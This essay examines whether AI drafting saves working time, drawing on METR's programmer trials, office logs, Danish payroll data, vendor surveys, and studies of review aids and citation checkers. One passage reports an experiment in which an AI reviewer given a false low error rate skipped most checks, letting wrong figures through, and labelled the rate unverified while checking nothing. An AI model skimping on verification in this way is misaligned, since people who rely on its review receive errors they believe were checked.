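Most faulty drafts never become scandals, because someone inside the organisation fixes them. Tate and Yang, who study information management in New Zealand, heard at a panel discussion with people from industry that "content creators" can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes on a subject they may not know. The creators send it to an expert for a "sanity check", and the expert spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Tate and Yang write that creators used to do about 80% of the work and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have now reversed.

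We can't tell from the shares alone whether reviewers have four times as much work. Suppose a report used to take 40 hours, of which the reviewer spent eight. The table shows three ways the reviewer could now account for 80% of the total.

| Reviewer's hours | Creator's hours | Total | Saved | Reviewer's work compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 30 | The same |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 2.5 times as much |
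| 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 times as much |

In the first row, AI has made the whole job four times faster and nobody is worse off. In the second, the organisation saves 15 hours per report, but its most expensive expert spends 12 more hours on each one. A manager who looks at the total will be pleased, while the expert has to find the extra time. Tate and Yang don't give hours from before and after, so we can't tell from their account which row is typical. But their reviewers felt overloaded, which the first row wouldn't explain unless the number of reports had also grown.

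Some of those reviewers told Tate and Yang they sometimes had to "let it go" because they couldn't keep up. Tate and Yang also worry that when an overloaded expert resigns, a more junior replacement may trust the AI more and sign faster, which would clear the backlog but let more errors through. In Lockey and Gillespie's survey, more than a quarter of employees said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. That figure doesn't show how many of them were repairing other people's drafts.

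### Is a signature enough?

One could reply that organisations solved this problem long ago by having someone sign the document. Partners in law firms and heads of department have always signed text that junior staff wrote. They know they will be blamed for errors, so they arrange whatever checking they think is needed, and it makes no difference to the client whether a graduate or a model wrote the first draft.

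Much of this is true. In Lijo's formula, a check should last longer when a missed error would be worse for the checker, and a signature makes missed errors worse for the signer. A signature also addresses the problem of the two reviewers who each relied on the other, provided that the signer asks who has checked the facts. Deloitte repaid part of its fee because the department knew whom to hold responsible.

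But a partner who signs a graduate's report can rely on the graduate usually having seen the books it cites and being able to produce them if asked. An AI draft may not offer that assurance. Deloitte's partner had the same formal role as always, and it did not prevent the invented references, perhaps because partners' checking habits had developed for drafts written by people.

Feigh argues that employers who hold people accountable for AI-assisted work must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it. Tate and Yang argue that a nominal "human in the loop" is not enough and that organisations must budget for review. Without that review, requiring a signature determines who is blamed for errors but does little to prevent them.

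Lack of time is a convincing explanation for the overloaded reviewers on Tate and Yang's panel, but less so for the public failures. If opening a source and confirming that it supports the sentence takes ten minutes, checking HHS's seven citations would have taken 70 minutes, and checking Deloitte's 141 footnotes about 24 hours. At A$250 an hour, the Deloitte check would have cost about A$5,900, or 1.3% of the fee. The firm could easily have found the time and money during a six-month project. Its staff also had the training, so it seems more likely that nobody was assigned to open the sources.

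Authority is harder to give a signer, because it includes being able to refuse to sign. The department's timetable gave Deloitte the final Thursday to deal with comments and formatting, and set delivery for the Friday. A partner who discovered on that Thursday that the references were unreliable would have had to ask the department for several more days. If the firm or the department would have treated that request as a failure, the partner would have been in Woods's double bind, forced to either delay a nearly finished report or sign it knowing the references were unreliable.

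## Whether the saved time shows up in the working week

The trials so far timed one document at a time. If the savings add up, people who draft with AI should finish the week's work sooner, get more done in the same hours or eventually earn more. The effect would be modest even if AI works well. Suppose someone spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing, and AI cuts that by 30%, as it did for the expert witness who wrote damage reports. This frees three hours, or 7.5% of the week, before subtracting the readers' extra time. Many people's weeks vary by more than that, so they can't easily tell what AI has changed. They judge by how fast the work feels, which can be badly misleading.

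### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best comparison of perceived and measured time savings comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the research group METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

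The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR doesn't sell AI tools, and it paid the programmers $150 an hour. They reported their own times, but they did this after each task and typically recorded their screens, and the researchers reviewed 143 hours of the recordings. This method is much better than asking people at the end of a month how long things took.

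The trial covered code, not documents, and the programmers used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Current tools are far better, so the 19% slowdown doesn't predict how AI would affect someone writing a memo today. The more lasting result is that skilled people doing familiar work misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

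The same data also support a slowdown of 24%. Lijo, who reanalysed them, traces the difference to two ways of averaging. The 24% is the increase in total time, which is the figure a manager paying for the hours would want. METR's method averages the proportional changes, so halving one task's time exactly offsets doubling another's. If two tasks take 100 minutes each by hand, and with AI one takes 60 minutes and the other 200, the total rises from 200 minutes to 260, or 30%, but METR's method gives a slowdown of only about 10%. In the real data, times varied more when programmers could use AI, so the total rose by more than the typical task did.

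Both figures include a correction because the coin flips probably assigned AI to harder tasks. The programmers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks where they could use AI and 106 for the rest. Without the correction, the increase in total time is 34%.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 programmers. METR's margin of error runs from 2% to 39% slower, and the range from a stricter method that Lijo applied just includes zero. The evidence that the programmers overestimated the saving is stronger, because their estimate of 20% would have been far off even if AI had made no difference.

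Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the trial can't show which tasks AI helped with. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. Programmers spent longer fixing their work after a colleague's review when they used AI, 14.9 minutes a task compared with 9.7 without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

### The people who won't work without AI

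METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers took part again, and this time AI cut their task time by an estimated 18%, compared with 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both margins of error include zero. The choice of average matters here too, since Lijo gets 25% for the returning programmers by counting total hours.

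METR considers these results unreliable because the people who gain most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and more and more programmers refused to take part, partly because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

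Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the time by about half. If the programmer submits only the first nine, the experiment will measure a cut of only 5%.

Timing was also a problem, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and couldn't say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and people, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% instead of 6%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. By late 2025, AI had probably stopped slowing experienced programmers down, but how much it sped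 them up is unknown. An office test of AI drafting will also be missing tasks and people if staff no longer want to write without AI.

Technical workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

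Part of that difference comes from people using AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, not from exaggeration. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

Some of the reported gain is probably exaggeration. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey may also have attracted enthusiasts.

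### What office software records

Office software can record how long people spend on their work, so researchers don't have to ask them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's AI assistant, which was built into the programs that people already used for email, documents and meetings. Half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms, chosen at random, got access for six months. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did.

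Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, which is a believable and worthwhile saving. Microsoft makes the tool and employs three of the four researchers, but random assignment and automatic logs make bias in the tool's favor less likely than it would be in a survey. Random assignment also means that busy people's greater interest in AI can't explain the difference.

The trial may still overstate the gain for a whole company. If people with the assistant sent more or longer emails to colleagues in both groups, everyone's reading time would rise, and a comparison between the groups would not show the increase. However, Dillon and colleagues describe the effects as mostly on things that workers could change by themselves, during the tool's first year on the market. A firm that reorganised its meetings and reports around AI might save more.

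By contrast, logs from the monitoring-software company ActivTrak showed no drop in time spent on any category of activity after workers adopted AI, Fortune (2026) reported. Time on email rose by 104% and time on messaging by 145%, and the average stretch of uninterrupted work became 9% shorter. According to ActivTrak, the comparison covers 10,584 people at 376 companies for 180 days before and after they adopted AI.

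These times are logged, so they don't depend on memory, but a lot besides AI can change in a year. People may take up AI because a project has become busier or because they have moved to a job with more correspondence. It would be odd for AI alone to double email time when a randomised trial found that AI reduced it. Perhaps some of the increase comes from everybody receiving more AI-written messages, an effect the Microsoft trial could have missed, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

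ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* in late October 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) presented the figure as users "working up to 90 minutes longer a day". The data cover 9,140 office workers and measure the span of the workday, not the time worked. Someone who leaves at four to collect a child and answers one email at nine has a very long span. "Up to" also means that 90 minutes is the largest gap, not the average.

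People who use AI differ in other ways from people who don't, which makes their working hours hard to compare. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 74% of those with a graduate degree use AI for work at least monthly, compared with 30% of high-school graduates. The time people report saving also rises with income and seniority. If senior, highly paid people already work the longest days, AI users will work longer days than non-users even if AI has no effect on their hours.

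ActivTrak's own earlier figures are another reason for caution. In its 2025 report on 218,900 employees at 777 companies, AI users' days were only eight minutes longer than other people's. The gap may have grown because people now use AI much more, or the two analyses may have compared different kinds of workers. ActivTrak sells software that tracks how staff spend their time, so it gains when employers worry about whether AI saves time. Still, its logs give some reason to doubt that AI has shortened the working day.

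### Hours and pay in Denmark

Payroll records are a stricter test because employers keep them for reasons unrelated to the research. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, office clerks, journalists, lawyers and teachers. Two University of Chicago research centres funded the study.

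As Rotenstein and colleagues did with AI scribes, Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between people who took up chatbots and similar people who didn't, so it doesn't matter if the users already worked longer hours. They found no effect on pay or hours, with a margin of error that rules out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily, for people who reported large gains, and at workplaces that encouraged the tools and invested in them.

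AI may still have saved time. In the study's first version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. In the latest version, 85% of users say they moved the time they saved to other tasks. Someone who saves an hour on one report and spends it on another works the same hours as before. The employer may get more work for the money, but the researchers couldn't test this because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

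Official hours are also an imprecise measure for salaried staff, who may stay late or leave early without any change on the payslip. The records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were common in offices. The 3% saving could be much larger by now, but hours and pay could still be unchanged if people keep filling the saved time with other work.

Pay did rise faster for chatbot users who changed occupation, but there were too few of them to affect the average. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, but people often change jobs to earn more, with or without AI, so chatbots may explain only part of the gain.

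### Hours spent correcting AI

Several companies have asked workers how many hours AI saves them and how many they spend correcting its work. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* concludes that rework takes up 37% of the time saved. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) calls making AI usable "botsitting" and finds that it takes 6.4 hours a week. A survey by the software company Foxit, described in Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, found that ordinary users spend slightly more time on review than they save.

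| Who answered | What the company that paid sells | Hours saved a week | Hours lost a week | What the lost hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 staff and leaders at large firms, all exposed to AI at work | Personnel software | 1 to 7 for most employees | 37% of the hours saved | Fixing poor AI work received from others |
| 6,000 computer-based workers in the US, UK and Australia | AI tools that search company data | 11 | 6.4 | Giving AI context, supervising it, fixing its mistakes, switching tools |
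| Office workers in the US and UK | Document software | 3.6 | 3.8 | Reviewing AI output |

Everyone in these surveys was recalling or guessing. METR's programmers couldn't tell whether AI had made a two-hour task faster or slower, so people are unlikely to judge a whole week accurately. Each survey also fits its sponsor's sales pitch. Workday wants employers to invest in their workforce, and Glean, whose product feeds company information to AI, blames the lost hours on AI that lacks context.

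The surveys also measure different things. Workday's respondents estimated the time they saved by using AI and the time they lost to other people's use of it. Comparing the two is useful to an employer because it sets the author's gain against the recipient's loss. But the comparison leaves out the time people spend fixing their own drafts, unless respondents had already subtracted it from their savings. Like the workslop survey, Workday's also doesn't measure the time people spend fixing colleagues' bad work done without AI.

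Workday's data is more encouraging than its headline. If 37% of the time saved goes on rework, 63% remains. Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently come out ahead, but it sorted people into four groups by whether they saved a lot of time or a little and whether they fixed a lot or a little. The 14% is probably the group that saves a lot and fixes little, so someone who saves six hours and spends three on repairs might not count as coming out ahead.

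Workday also reports that 77% of the employees who do the most rework check AI's output with "more rigor" than human work, but elsewhere in the report it describes the same 77% as using "the same or more rigor." If many of them check AI's work only as carefully as a colleague's, they may spend no extra time reviewing it.

Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides the 6.4 hours into 2.3 hours of supplying context (mostly prompting), 2.2 of supervising (the author's check) and 1.7 of debugging (repair), plus a small remainder. Glean subtracts the total from the 11 hours saved, which leaves 4.6. However, workers who are asked how much time AI saves them may already have subtracted the time they spend giving it context and correcting it.

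Glean's 6.4 hours are 37% of the time that people spend on AI (the match with Workday's 37% is a coincidence), which implies a total of about 17.3 hours a week. People use 6.2 of those hours to produce work and 4.7 to learn tools and build agents.

If the 11-hour saving already accounts for the 6.4 and 4.7 hours, people do in 17.3 hours what would take them 28.3 by hand. That 39% saving is close to the 40% in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, and it would mean that a 40-hour week now yields 51 hours' worth of work. But if people considered only the 6.2 productive hours when they estimated the saving, subtracting the 6.4 and 4.7 hours leaves nothing. Only 13% of Glean's respondents say that AI has significantly improved their organisation's performance, which makes a 39% saving hard to believe, though employees don't always know how their organisation is doing.

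The Foxit result is just as fragile because it compares two users' estimates that were about equal. Users reported saving 3 hours 36 minutes a week and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on review, a loss of 14 minutes. If review actually took a tenth less time than they reported, the loss would become a gain of nine minutes.

Accounting Today also describes a survey by Sage, which sells accounting software, in which 48% of finance staff said they spend at least 15 hours a week on verification and 19% said they spend more than 30. Finance staff already checked figures before AI, so those reporting more than 30 hours are probably counting much of their ordinary job.

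Weekly totals also combine time saved on documents with time saved on other tasks. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites US Census Bureau data from August 2026 in which 37% of workers said they used AI at work to search for information or get technical help, and 32% said they used it to write or draft text. A person who saves two hours by finding things faster and loses one fixing drafts will report a saving, and the survey won't show the time lost on drafting.

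### Where the hours go

Suppose AI saves someone three hours a week. Their working week gets shorter only if they use that time to go home early. If they take on more work instead, the employer gets more documents for the same pay, and if they spend the time on an extra round of editing, the documents get better.

Many people take on more work, and not always by choice. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 American workers in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 26% of those who used AI put the saved time into extra tasks, and 46% said they were expected to handle more after they started using it. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 66% of people at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI said their employer now expects more, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding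 employers may also be the ones that push AI hardest, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

When Workday asked 1,700 business leaders where the gains from AI go, 53% mentioned more strategic tasks, 45% a lighter workload for employees, and 32% more output without hiring. They could evidently choose several answers, and a lighter workload is an easy one to select. Humlum and Vestergaard's payroll records show no sign of lighter workloads up to the end of 2024.

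Some of the extra work exists only because of AI. At Danish workplaces with no AI policy or training, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 17% at workplaces that promoted AI. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of AI, and these presumably included reading and correcting colleagues' drafts.

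Better quality is harder to see because it changes neither hours nor pay. Some programmers in METR's second experiment said their finished work differed when they could use AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. The eye surgeons' longer and more complete answers are another example. If people use the saved time to improve a document, the measured time will not fall, though the reader may well be better off.

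The fall in out-of-hours work in the Microsoft trial is the best sign that some people use the saved time to rest. Others may be resting without saying so. In Glean's survey, 36% of the people who said that AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work hid how much it helped them. Glean thinks that workers fear looking replaceable, but they may also not want managers to fill the time they save with more work.

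The gains are also very uneven. Lazer and colleagues found that only a third of American workers save an hour or more a week with AI, while the 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. These figures rely on workers' recall, but if they are roughly right, a manager can learn little about any one person from the average. If one analyst on a team of ten saves ten hours a week and the other nine people save half an hour each, the average is about an hour and a half. If the manager raises everyone's targets to match, those nine will have to work almost an hour longer each week than they did before AI.

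## What makes review cheaper

According to the GDPval figures, checking a draft takes about a quarter as long as doing the whole task by hand, so further savings have to come mostly from shortening the check. Lijo predicts that drafts designed to be easier to verify would save time and let fewer errors through, but he hasn't tested this.

When errors are easier to find, it can also make sense to check for longer. In the earlier example, an error took five minutes to find on average, and a draft with a 1% chance of an error justified 0.8 minutes of checking, which would catch 15% of errors. If errors took half as long to find, the same draft would justify 2.1 minutes, which would catch 58%. An office that makes its reliable drafts easier to check might find that people spend longer on them, which would be a good result because they would catch more errors.

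### Links from claims to sources

Before checkers can judge a claim, they have to find the passage that would confirm or contradict it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time people save when software finds the passage for them. In the study, 162 crowdworkers judged answers that AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

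| What people saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the overall acceptance and accuracy rates, and they assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, but the pattern is clear. The paragraphs saved 28% of the time without letting more errors through, though people also rejected more correct answers, which somebody would have to spend time on. The AI explanations saved 45% of the time, but people then accepted most of the wrong answers. Compared with the whole article, the explanations saved about 20 seconds an answer and let through ten more wrong answers per hundred reviewed, so they are worth using only if accepting a wrong answer is less harmful than losing about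 three and a half minutes.

The test was unfair to the explanations, because the researchers' prompt asked the model to justify the answer, while participants read that a different AI would check it. An AI that looked for faults might do better. When an answer combined several parts of the article, such as a list of recommendations, people judged it best with the whole article, although its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance. Much of what matters in a board paper combines information in this way.

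In a small test with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that people often went back to keyword search when the passages were missing or insufficient. Long passages were hard to use even when they contained nothing unnecessary.

Even with source links, the reader also has to check every claim. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the links in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM don't show which sentences are likely to be wrong. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 200 claims would still take 110 minutes with paragraphs, compared with 153 with whole articles.

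PaperTrail, a tool for researchers, splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out. Showing what was left out helps reviewers catch omissions, which line-by-line checking misses. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text, once with the tool and once with ordinary source citations. They trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but they changed about as much of the text as they did with ordinary citations, because they were short of time and found the interface cluttered.

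A draft is also easier to check if the model worked only from documents the checker knows. *Verified, not generated* argues that the checker then has to compare the draft with those documents, instead of with everything that might be true. Someone still has to make the comparison, because the model can invent things.

A program can trace some figures to their source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes one that compares the numbers in papers written by AI agents with the agents' results. The researchers tested it against labels from people who worked blind. The hard part is matching a number to the right result, since there may be thousands of entries and the same value can appear for different quantities. A company report whose figures all come from one spreadsheet should be easier to check.

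### Shorter drafts

Shortening a draft saves reading time, but it saves more time by removing claims that readers would otherwise check. Suppose a 4,000-word brief contains 40 claims worth checking and a 1,000-word version contains 15. If each claim takes two minutes to check, a reader spends about 97 minutes on the long version, including 17 minutes of reading, and 34 minutes on the short one. An author who spends half an hour cutting the brief saves five readers more than five hours in total.

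Those numbers are invented, and none of the trials covered so far timed readers on long and short versions of the same AI draft. The argument for cutting is still strong, because the author only has to cut once, whereas every reader has to work out what to skip if the draft is left long.

Having the model shorten a draft is riskier than having a person do it. Deloitte traced the errors in its Australian report partly to its staff's use of AI to shorten a summary of a court case. An author who asks for a shorter version has to check it again, because the model may have changed a claim or dropped the condition that made it true.

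### Settling the plan before drafting

A reader who thinks a report answers the wrong question can object to a one-page outline in five minutes. If the objection comes only after the draft is finished, a week of work might be wasted. The climate scientists in Buck and colleagues' study spent 11% of their logged hours on the outline, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this stage, so it can't show whether outlining saved time.

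The closest experiment tested planning by individuals, not agreement within a team. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people each write two briefs with AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half of them had to answer questions before the model wrote anything. They set out the message, the reader and what the reader should do afterwards, then chose the structure, the kinds of analysis and the points to consider critically. Everyone wrote the second brief without these questions.

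People who had the prompts wrote better first briefs, by 0.29 of the typical spread in scores, but took 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4. They also found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. If four people read the brief, each would have to save about three minutes of review to make up for the extra 11.4 minutes of writing. Nobody timed any readers, so we don't know whether they would save that much.

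People may need the extra time only at first. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes, and the group that had used the prompts earlier still wrote better briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations. The second task came right after the first, so the habit may fade within days.

An AI judge gave these scores, which showed only a small gain in the first brief, 0.09 points on a four-point scale. People who rated a sample of 107 briefs found a larger gain, 0.44 points, with the biggest difference in feasibility. But they saw the formatting, and briefs written with the prompts had more headings, which may have raised their ratings.

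Planning may also help authors answer questions later. After three days, 65% of the people who had used the prompts could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half the participants came back for this test, and naming the topic is an easy task. It is more worrying that so many people in both groups had forgotten what they wrote about.

These prompts could fail because many people will skip a planning step that feels unhelpful if they can switch it off. Kewenig and colleagues offered a £20 bonus for each brief that ranked in the top five, yet on the second brief 37% of participants who had used the prompts and 44% of the others pasted a large part of the instructions into the AI.

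### Building the analysis step by step

An author can also develop an analysis with the model piece by piece and read each part as it appears. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* with 800 online participants, few of whom were likely to be professional negotiators. Each had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation with a militia commander over food aid to a refugee camp, using 15 documents totaling about 7,000 words.

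One group received a complete AI analysis of both sides' positions, common ground and possible deals. Another started with only the headings, and the analysis filled in as they questioned the AI. A third group had an ordinary chatbot, and a fourth had no AI. Afterwards, everyone answered written questions using their notes but not the documents, and the researchers scored how many important points each person covered.

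People who received the complete analysis rated their mental effort at 6.55 out of 7, and those who built it in steps rated theirs at 6.17. The difference is modest, about a third of the typical spread in ratings. The complete analysis probably felt harder because people had to read it as well as the case files. Answers from people who built the analysis in steps covered about three percentage points more of the important material, but this could be chance.

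The experiment provides little evidence about time savings, because everyone had the same 15 minutes. None of the AI groups found the preparation easier than the group without AI, though together they covered 3.7 points more material. Fewer than half the people assigned to either of the two structured versions finished the study and were included in the results, so those who stayed may differ from those who left.

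Building the analysis in steps also didn't make people check it. Participants asked the AI to verify, defend or correct a claim in only 2.4% of their 2,992 messages. If an author accepts each piece without checking, the errors will still be in the final document for colleagues to find. Those colleagues don't get the benefit of steps either, because they receive the whole analysis at once, like the group that found it more demanding.

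### Rules for senders

Many offices could ask authors to disclose when they have used AI, but this helps readers only if it shows them where to look. Meyers and colleagues found that supervisors trusted far fewer employees who had used AI, so a label with no other detail may lead every reader to check everything. The wording seems to matter, at least to AI reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of research papers didn't mark a paper down when its authors disclosed AI assistance, but all of them did when they disclosed that AI had done all the work.

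A more useful note would list which parts the author has checked, and against what. For study materials, *Verified, not generated* recommends a label that discloses the AI's role and names the expert who checked the text. In an office, a note like "I checked the figures in section 3 against the ledger, and nobody has checked section 4" takes a minute to write and could save each reader from rechecking section 3. Such notes work only if authors are honest and specific, because readers learn nothing from "reviewed by a human" once everyone adds it to every document.

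Another rule is that authors must be able to defend every sentence. The tianpan.co post about design proposals suggests a 30-minute meeting in which the author presents nothing and reviewers ask questions that the document should answer. With the author and four reviewers, the meeting takes two and a half person-hours. If it replaces four half-day readings, it saves most of two working days. But if the reviewers also read the document as carefully as before, the meeting is extra work.

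Such a meeting is a better test of the argument than of the facts, because an author who has thought hard about a migration will explain it well even if one of the figures is wrong. The post therefore also suggests that authors write a short opening themselves, giving the hardest trade-off, the best argument against the proposal and the measurement that would show it had failed. Before sending the draft, they would ask an AI for objections to it and attach those objections with their replies. All of this is one blogger's advice, and the post reports no trial of it.

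Offices can also shorten the queue by limiting which documents get a careful review. In the post's proposal, each senior reviewer commits to a fixed number of careful reviews, and only decisions that are hard to reverse get one. In the earlier example, a reviewer spent five hours on each document and 80% of the week on reviews, and the average document waited 20 working hours. If a quarter of those documents no longer needed a careful review, reviews would take up 60% of the week, and the average wait would fall to seven and a half hours.

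The drawback is that more errors get through in the documents that skip careful review. Authors also have a reason to describe their proposals as easy to reverse when they aren't, and the post says that organisations should punish this mislabelling hardest. A limit on how many proposals are reviewed works best when it makes authors choose which ones to submit. If five proposals arrive each week and the reviewer reads two, the pile grows by three a week unless authors withdraw some or write fewer.

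### AI reviewers

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues that people shouldn't check AI output at all. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A colleague can keep up with the code a developer writes in a day, but not with the code a model can produce. Reviewers then tire, cut corners and finally approve everything, so he thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI to do both the writing and the reviewing.

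The premise is too strong for most offices. A model could write fifty strategy memos in a morning, but a company that needs one can ask for just one. His argument fits better where outsiders decide how many documents arrive, as with court filings or papers sent to a journal. Checking can also cost more than writing when machines do both. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that checking false articles with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them with a model.

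Lijo tested an AI reviewer on the kind of brief his two imaginary analysts had to write. Each brief gave nine figures, the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from reports the companies filed after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't rely on memory. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the drafts, such as a number from the wrong quarter or the wrong company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief.

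The reviewer's prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly did this arithmetic and checked either everything or nothing. It looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate, and checked all nine lines in every review at 10% or more.

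Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% of the 40 drafts had a wrong figure, when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of all the drafts. When he told it the true rate, it looked something up in every draft and no wrong figure got through. Using the time values in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes a draft but lost 135.

In these tests, the reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked at a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

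The simplest remedy may be to leave the error rate out of the prompt. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about who had written the drafts, it checked every line of all 20. An office could also fix the number of lookups in advance instead of letting the reviewer choose.

The same experiment shows that review can be wasted when the drafting model makes no errors. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In 20 comparisons, drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone. Neither method let an error through.

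This result comes from one reviewer model, on a task where every answer is a number on a page. The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. An AI reviewer can't look up whether a recommendation is wise, and in the earlier test of how well AI judges assess other AI output, the judge was right only 65.3% of the time. For a report that mixes figures and judgement, AI could check the figures and leave the human reviewer more time for the judgements.

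### Automatic citation checkers

Programs are well suited to finding invented references, because a real paper usually appears in some database. People rarely check references well. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers and found that 76.7% don't check them thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

The difficulty with citation checkers is false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on 2,526 references, some real and some faulty in 14 different ways. Individual checkers wrongly flagged from 4% to 70% of the real references. If 2% of references are fake, which the researchers consider realistic, most flags will be false alarms. The table applies the measured rates to a report with 200 references, four of them fake.

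| Checker | Fakes flagged, out of 4 | Real references flagged, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6 | 138 |
| Two-stage checker | 4.0 | 7 |

Looking up only the references that a checker flags can save most of the checking time, even though only one in every six to ten flags from the best ordinary checkers is a real fake. If each lookup takes two minutes, checking a list of 200 references takes 6 hours 40 minutes. Looking up only the 35 or so that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags takes about 70 minutes and misses, on average, one fake in every three such lists. Looking up DeepSeek's flags would take nearly five hours and find no more fakes.

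Letting a model search databases helped it catch more fake references but also made it flag more real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged more than three times as many real references with this access as without it. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it, and every database lacks some real papers. Many models also wrongly flag recent papers because they treat anything published after their training as suspicious. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on newer papers.

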